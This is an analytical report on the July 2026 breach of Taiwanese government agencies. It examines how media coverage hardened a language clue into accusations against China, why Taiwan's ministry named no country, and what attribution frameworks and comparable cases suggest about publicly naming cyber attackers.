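Many outlets worked from the Financial Times story. OODA Loop carried it under a headline about "China-linked hackers", while Taiwan's Central News Agency was more careful and put 疑 ("suspected") in its Chinese headline. CyberScoop named no attacker in its headline but referred to suspected Chinese hackers in its first sentence. Tom's Hardware kept the word "suspected" but credited the story to an Israeli firm, which could suggest that the firm, Dream, had itself pointed to China. PCMag's headline simply referred to "Chinese Hackers".

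TechRadar went further, tying the attack to Chinese hackers in its headline and saying in the summary below that China had launched it. The summary's claim is stronger because it accuses a state, whereas Chinese hackers could be private citizens. The security company Security Arsenal blamed a suspected "state-sponsored group" in a blog post and referred readers to Dream, which had not reached that conclusion. The post also dates the attack to July 2025, a year early.

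| Wording | Source | What it asserts |
|---|---|---|
| "Chinese-language operator" | Dream | A language |
| Linked to China, "whether public or private" | Experts in Liu's report | Some tie to China, probably |
| "Suspected Chinese hackers" | CyberScoop | Nationality, with doubt |
| "Chinese Hackers" | PCMag | Nationality as fact |
| "Suspected China-linked state-sponsored group" | Security Arsenal | State backing, with doubt |
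| "China launched" | TechRadar | State responsibility as fact |

Headline writers are short of space, and "suspected" is an easy word to cut. "Chinese" can also describe a language, a person's nationality or a government, so they can turn Dream's finding about language into an accusation against a state without inventing anything.

Some outlets avoided this. Kurier's *Taiwan* (2026), published in Austria, stated directly under its headline that China had not been mentioned. CPO Magazine said that there was no formal attribution yet, then added that the evidence probably pointed to hackers based in China. A language clue does not justify saying where the hackers were based, but readers can at least tell that this is an inference.

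Later writers are likely to see the stronger versions of the claim first, because a search for the attack brings up headlines rather than the wording of Dream's analysis. Repetition can also make the evidence look broader than it is, because the articles that call the hackers Chinese still depend on one company's reading of one archive.

### Beijing's response and later attributions

CNN asked China's foreign ministry, its Taiwan Affairs Office and its Cyberspace Administration for comment, but Liu's report of 13 August contains no answer from any of them. As of early December 2026, no Chinese authority appears to have spoken publicly about the July attack.

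Beijing's silence does not show that it was responsible. Taipei had accused nobody, so Beijing had no official charge to reject, and a reply would have drawn more attention to the story. A denial would also have been weak evidence of innocence, since a government would be likely to issue one whether it had ordered the attack or knew nothing of it.

No government appears to have attributed the attack to China since August, and no second research company appears to have matched the operators to a named group. Tenable's ranking of the possible culprits is the most detailed outside assessment, but it relies on Dream's evidence and adds none from the attackers' systems. On the public evidence, the operator very probably read Chinese and quite probably had some connection with mainland China. The Chinese state is only suspected of having ordered or paid for the attack.

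## Why Taiwan said "overseas" and named no country

The ministry said on 13 August that it had finished investigating the source of the attack. 謝's report of the press release describes that source only as "overseas". As of early December 2026, no Taiwanese official appears to have explained publicly why the ministry did not name a country.

On 12 August the ministry's spokesperson cited confidentiality in refusing to discuss the attack at all, according to the Central News Agency's summary. By the next day the ministry was willing to discuss the attack's timing, method and rough origin. Officials may have continued to treat the attacker's identity as confidential, but none of them has said so.

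The Chinese word in the release, 境外 ("outside the borders"), suits a Taiwanese official because it covers China without raising the question of whether China is a foreign country, on which Taiwan's parties disagree. Unlike "overseas", it also recalls Taiwan's Anti-Infiltration Act of 2020, which uses the phrase "hostile forces outside the borders". President Lai Ching-te said in March 2025 that China fits that definition. Many Taiwanese readers would have thought of China first, but the word isn't a coded accusation, since Newtalk's account of a later interview with the minister, Lin Yi-jing, uses it for attacks from China, Russia, North Korea and Iran.

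### How governments decide whether to name an attacker

Thomas Rid and Ben Buchanan argued in *Attributing Cyber Attacks* (2015) that attribution isn't a technical puzzle that investigators either solve or fail to solve. They described it as a process of reducing uncertainty on three levels:

- **Technical.** Analysts use logs, malware and servers to establish how the attack worked.
- **Operational.** Analysts combine those findings with other information, such as the choice of victims and secret intelligence. They work out what kind of attacker would do this and test rival explanations.
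- **Strategic.** Political leaders and their advisers judge who was responsible and why, how much it matters, and how to respond.

How much effort a government puts into identifying an attacker, and how certain it wants to be, depends on what is at stake. The ministry's findings on source, methods and extent could be almost entirely technical, and its staff could have completed them without anyone more senior deciding whether Beijing was responsible.

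Rid and Buchanan treat communication as part of attribution. A government that publishes details is easier to believe, and outside experts may correct its mistakes or add their own evidence. But the government may also lose a secret source.

Florian Egloff and Max Smeets looked more closely at the decision to go public in *Publicly attributing cyber attacks* (2021). They argue that a government needs to understand five things before it names anyone. Applied to the July attack, these look roughly as follows:

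| Consideration | The July attack, on the public evidence |
|---|---|
| The operation | Theft of data from civilian agencies, with no known damage to public services |
| The attacker | A Chinese-language operator, matched to no known group |
| The geopolitical situation | Chinese military pressure, and hacking accusations from both sides |
| Allies | No allied government had accused anyone of this attack |
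| The law | Blaming a state requires a link between that state and the hackers |

The legal test for holding China responsible is stricter than the everyday sense of "linked to China". Under the usual rules of state responsibility, a government is responsible for what its own agencies do and for what people do on its instructions or under its direction or control.

Egloff and Smeets conclude that more public attribution isn't always better. They advise governments to keep a consistent goal and to assess the possible harm case by case. This is hard because a government that names attackers only when it is convenient will seem to have no policy.

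In 2015, a group of government experts at the United Nations agreed on a similar caution. Under one of their voluntary norms, a state facing a cyber incident should consider all relevant information, including the wider context, the difficulty of attribution and the consequences. The experts added that evidence that an attack was launched from a state's territory or equipment may not be enough to blame that state, and that governments should substantiate their accusations. The General Assembly then called on all members to follow the experts' report.

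Taiwan is not a UN member and had no part in this, but other governments would probably judge an accusation from Taipei by much the same standard. Under the norm, a government should take care before blaming another state, but it may name one and does not have to publish its evidence. Jeremy Wright, then Britain's attorney general, said in 2018 that international law does not require governments to publish such evidence.

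### Possible reasons for the ministry's choice

Since no official has explained the choice, each of the following explanations is an inference. Several could be true at once.

The ministry may not have had evidence good enough to publish, and its own statistics show how little it could have learned from network addresses. 數位發展部's *114年度國家資通安全情勢報告* (2026), the ministry's security report on 2025, sorts the attacks its monitoring detected by the machine that relayed them. About 60% of those machines' addresses were abroad, and of these, 52% were in the United States, 11% in the Netherlands and 6% in Japan. No other country can have had more than 6%, so China's share was small, even though the National Security Bureau attributes millions of attacks a day to it.

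The ministry calls these machines stepping stones, meaning it doesn't assume the attackers are in the same place. If the July hackers also rented servers abroad, investigators could have been sure that the attack came from overseas without knowing which country was responsible. Naming the country that hosted the servers might have meant naming the United States.

However, the minister has since mentioned China when discussing one break-in, based on evidence the public could not check. On 18 November, Lin answered questions in a legislative committee about 91APP, which runs online shops for other businesses and had lost 7.9 million records. According to 報新聞's *91APP個資外洩 林宜敬：兩套軟體未適時更新* (2026), he said that an AI attack tool from China had quickly scanned the company's systems and broken in through two programs it had failed to update. "From China" could mean that someone made the tool there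 or ran it from there, and Lin did not blame the Chinese state.

Weak evidence is therefore a good reason not to accuse Beijing in August, but it doesn't fully explain why the ministry avoided even a loose remark of this kind. For instance, the ministry could have confirmed that the operators appeared to write Chinese, which Dream had already made public.

Taiwan may have named no country in order to **protect its sources**, though this explanation is harder to test. Its intelligence services may have had access to a server or a person in China, and accusing a particular unit could have prompted that unit to look for the leak. But a government can name a state and keep its evidence secret, and Taipei could have cited Dream's public analysis for at least part of the case. Protecting sources is therefore a better explanation for the missing evidence than for the missing name. It would explain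 the missing name only if Taiwan knew something so specific that the accusation itself would reveal how it knew. No public information can confirm that or rule it out.

Another possible reason is that the Ministry of Digital Affairs protects networks and leaves it to the National Security Bureau to say who is attacking them. In January 2026 the Bureau named five hacking groups that it considers Chinese. By contrast, the ministry's report on 2025 cites security companies when it discusses foreign hackers, using the American company CrowdStrike for the growth of Chinese groups and ESET for the Russian group Sandworm.

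The minister himself doesn't keep to this division. In an interview published by the Austrian newspaper *Der Standard* on 10 November, he named China, Russia, North Korea and Iran as the main sources of attacks on Taiwan, according to Newtalk. He also said that Chinese and Russian hackers jointly attacked the island in 2022, while Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the US House of Representatives, was visiting.

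If there is a division of labour, the Bureau would also be expected to name somebody for the July attack, but it appears not to have done so. It may be waiting for its next yearly analysis, which will be its first routine opportunity and is due in January 2027 if it keeps to the same schedule.

Taiwan's government has publicly blamed Chinese groups for particular attacks, so any **habit of naming China in totals but not in single incidents** does not extend to the whole government. In August 2020 the justice ministry's Investigation Bureau accused Chinese groups, including BlackTech and Taidoor, of hacking at least ten government agencies since 2018, partly through the agencies' technology suppliers. Lin's remarks about Pelosi's visit and 91APP also concerned particular events. In the *Der Standard* interview he also said that a Taiwanese security company had helped detect Chinese hackers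 at two Finnish companies, so he was prepared to repeat attributions in cases his ministry had not investigated.

The evidence does fit a narrower habit of naming no country in technical accounts. The ministry's report on 2025 describes five types of incident at government agencies and five waves of targeted malicious emails without naming a state behind any of them. These accounts were written to help agencies protect themselves. The press release of 13 August resembles them, with its monitoring units, stepping stones and defensive measures. But even the audience doesn't fully predict whether Lin will name a country. On 4 November he spoke to a conference with officials from the United States, Japan, Britain and Canada, and in 謝's report of the speech he gave the daily number of intrusion attempts without naming a country. Six days later the Austrian interview appeared, in which he named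 four.

The events of that week give little support to the idea that **political timing** encouraged restraint. A government trying to avoid a quarrel with Beijing would hardly have criticized it so openly. Taiwan was holding its annual Han Kuang military exercise, and China had just announced a joint naval exercise with Indonesia off Taiwan's east coast. Headlines linked from the Central News Agency's story show that the Mainland Affairs Council, which handles relations with China, condemned the joint exercise as a violation of sovereignty, and that the foreign ministry called Beijing the only side looking for trouble. On the day of the confirmation, Focus Taiwan also carried an American appeal to China to stop its military pressure.

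Domestic politics probably also gave the government a reason to name China. Taiwan held local elections at the end of November, and by August President Lai was already raising Chinese interference in the campaign. An accusation of hacking would have supported his argument. It might equally have led the opposition to ask why the public had heard nothing for a month, but that was a reason to say little about the attack in general, not specifically to leave out China.

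One plausible diplomatic motive is that officials wanted to avoid a new dispute with China before the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) leaders' meeting in November. China chaired the forum in 2026, and Taiwan, which takes part under the name Chinese Taipei, needs the host's cooperation to attend meetings. Nothing published shows that anyone at the ministry considered this.

**Lack of time** probably played a part. An official accusation against China would normally involve the president's security advisers, the intelligence services and the Mainland Affairs Council, and the ministry issued its release within about a day of the newspaper's story. This would explain the wording on 13 August, but not why the government still named no country in the following months, when it had time to do so.

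Taiwan most likely named no country because its evidence was weak and the ministry's practice is to leave states out of technical notices. This explanation doesn't depend on a secret source or a decision to spare Beijing, and it is consistent with how freely the minister speaks about China in general. It would be wrong if the government had strong evidence in August and senior officials chose to withhold the name, which the public record can't rule out.

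### How Singapore, the Czech Republic and Taiwan's police chose

Three cases from 2025 show how much a government can reveal without revealing everything.

| Case | When the attack took place | When officials spoke | Whom they named | State accused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore's critical infrastructure | Still under way | July 2025 | The group UNC3886 | None |
| Czech foreign ministry | From 2022 | May 2025 | The group APT31 | China |
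| Taiwanese hospitals | Early 2025 | April 2025 | A 20-year-old man from Zhejiang, in eastern China | None |
| Taiwanese government agencies | July 2026 | August 2026 | Nobody | None |

K. Shanmugam, Singapore's coordinating minister for national security, named UNC3886 in a speech but declined to discuss who was behind it. Google's security company, Mandiant, had already described the group as linked to China, so anyone could find the reported link with a web search. Shanmugam later said that naming a country was not in Singapore's interest at that point. China's embassy still objected to press reports that connected the group with China.

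Naming UNC3886 led defenders to several years of published research on how the group breaks in and hides. Singapore also avoided formally accusing one of its largest trading partners. Taiwan could have named a group only if its investigators had matched the July hackers to a known one, which Dream had not managed to do.

The **Czech government** accused China outright of attacking an unclassified foreign ministry network. It said an investigation by its intelligence services and cybersecurity agency had given it a high degree of certainty that the attacker was APT31, a group associated with China's Ministry of State Security. The foreign minister summoned the Chinese ambassador, and the European Union and NATO issued statements of support. China's embassy rejected the accusation.

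The Czech government published very little technical evidence. Its accusation was believable partly because other governments had already linked APT31 to the Chinese state and the campaign had lasted long enough for several agencies to study it. The Taiwanese ministry spoke six weeks after the first activity in Dream's account. Taiwan is in neither the EU nor NATO, so it could not have counted on either for a supporting statement, though the United States might well have backed it.

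The hospital attacks are the closest comparison because the investigators were Taiwanese. Hackers calling themselves CrazyHunter attacked MacKay Memorial Hospital in Taipei and several other organisations with ransomware, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays. About two months after the attack on MacKay, Taiwan's Criminal Investigation Bureau publicly identified a Chinese man as the suspect. The police were accusing an individual of a crime, so they did not need to decide whether he was connected to Beijing.

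Extortion gives investigators more leads than spying does, because an extortionist has to contact the victim and arrange a payment, and both can leave a trail. Nobody appears to have demanded money after the July attack. If the police had nonetheless found an individual suspect in China, they could have announced it in the same way, without accusing the Chinese government. They had made no such announcement by early December, which suggests they had no such suspect, although police may also keep quiet while they collect evidence.

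### The case for naming and the case for silence

Naming an attacker can warn others, and naming the hacking group is most useful because defenders then know which methods to look for. Naming a state helps defenders less, and a Taiwanese administrator who hears "China" learns little he didn't already assume. It may matter more to the people whose records the hackers stole. Justice ministry employees might expect fraudulent phone calls if a criminal has their details, and an approach from an intelligence officer if a state does.

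A government can also use an accusation to put diplomatic pressure on another state, but Taipei has few ways to do this. It has no formal relations with Beijing, so it has no Chinese ambassador to summon or expel. It can prosecute individuals, restrict Chinese products or ask friendly governments to impose sanctions, but to get sanctions it would need evidence that those governments accept.

In Taiwan's case, the strongest argument for naming a culprit is probably that it would help win allied support. In his interview Lin compared the island to a honeypot, a decoy computer that attracts hackers so that defenders can study them. He urged European democracies to cooperate with Taiwan and warned that they too would face more attacks that use AI. A documented attack with a named culprit would support this appeal much better than a figure of 2.8 million attempts a day, most of which are trivial.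 The July attack would be an obvious example, but it does not appear in Newtalk's long summary of the interview.

*Beyond Naming and Shaming* (Finnemore and Hollis, 2020) argues that accusations can also help governments work out which kinds of hacking they consider unacceptable, even if the accused state feels no shame. If victims say nothing, a practice may come to seem normal. This argument is weaker for the theft of government records, because most states spy on each other's ministries and few want a rule against it. It would be stronger for the nuclear safety agency and the energy companies, but the public evidence shows only that they were scanned.

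The most serious risk of naming a country is naming the wrong one. In February 1998, while the United States was preparing for possible air strikes on Iraq, hackers broke into a series of American military computers. Officials suspected Iraq, but the hackers turned out to be two teenagers in California and a young Israeli who had been advising them. The political situation had made Iraq the natural suspect, much as China is whenever someone attacks Taiwan. A mistaken accusation in 2026 would have made Taiwan's later accusations less credible, including those backed by good evidence.

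Naming a country can also expose how a government identified the attacker, even when it intends to keep that secret. In December 2014 the FBI blamed North Korea for a destructive attack on Sony Pictures but released only part of its evidence, and many security specialists were not convinced. A month later The New York Times reported, citing officials and a leaked document, that American intelligence had broken into North Korean networks years before the attack. The doubts had put pressure on the American government to explain how it knew, and the explanation gave North Korea a reason to search its systems. Taiwan would probably have faced similar demands for proof, especially because the best public evidence belongs to a private company that will not share its data.

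Escalation is also a risk, but probably a smaller one. A counter-accusation from Beijing could have personal consequences for Taiwanese officials. In June 2025, police in Guangzhou offered rewards for information on 20 people who they said worked for a Taiwanese military hacking unit. A military response to an accusation of data theft is much less likely. Blanchard and Satter noted in their report on the July attack that Taiwan already blames China for millions of attacks a day. One more accusation would not change relations much.

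The argument for not naming a country after the July attack depends mainly on how good the evidence was. If the ministry knew only what Dream has published, accusing the Chinese state would have been reckless. If it could connect the operators to a Chinese agency, it had fairly strong reasons to say so, because Taiwan needs foreign support and has already suffered most of the diplomatic damage that comes from accusing China.

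### Whether naming deters hackers

There is little evidence that public attribution stops hackers. In February 2013 Mandiant tied a group it called APT1 to a unit of the Chinese army and published the group's tools and network addresses. The hackers went quiet, replaced much of what Mandiant had exposed, and were attacking American targets again within about three months. Mandiant disrupted their work for a while, mainly because it published technical details along with the name. Dream has published no such details about the July attack, so an accusation from Taipei alone would have disrupted the operators even less.

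In May 2014 the US Justice Department charged five officers of the same unit, and the security company FireEye reported in *Red Line Drawn* (2016) that break-ins by groups based in China had fallen from the middle of 2014. China was also reorganising its armed forces during this period, and in 2015 Washington threatened sanctions and then reached an agreement with Beijing against stealing trade secrets. The charges may have contributed to the decline, but nobody can separate their effect from that of these other events. The agreement also did not cover ordinary spying on governments, which the July attack most resembles.

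Later cases give less reason to expect that naming hackers will stop them. Britain and the European Union publicly linked APT31 to hacking from China in July 2021, and the Czech government blamed the same group for a campaign that began in 2022. Taiwan's investigators named BlackTech in 2020, and in January 2026 the National Security Bureau still listed it among the main Chinese groups attacking the island.

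None of this shows how much hacking there would have been without the accusations. Governments also tend to name the most persistent groups, which are the least likely to stop. Still, naming alone probably rarely deters a state's hackers for long, and it probably works better when combined with sanctions, prosecutions or the exposure of their tools. A private hacker may react differently, because someone who works alone and has no government to protect him has more to fear from an arrest warrant, particularly if he travels.

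Deterrence was therefore a poor reason for the ministry to accuse China in August. But the ministry could have said much more than "overseas" without accusing any state or revealing a secret method. It could have said whether the source it had found was a server, a person or an organisation, how confident it was, and whether its investigators agreed with Dream that the operator wrote Chinese. The public would then have had a better idea of whether the ministry didn't know who was responsible or had decided not to say.
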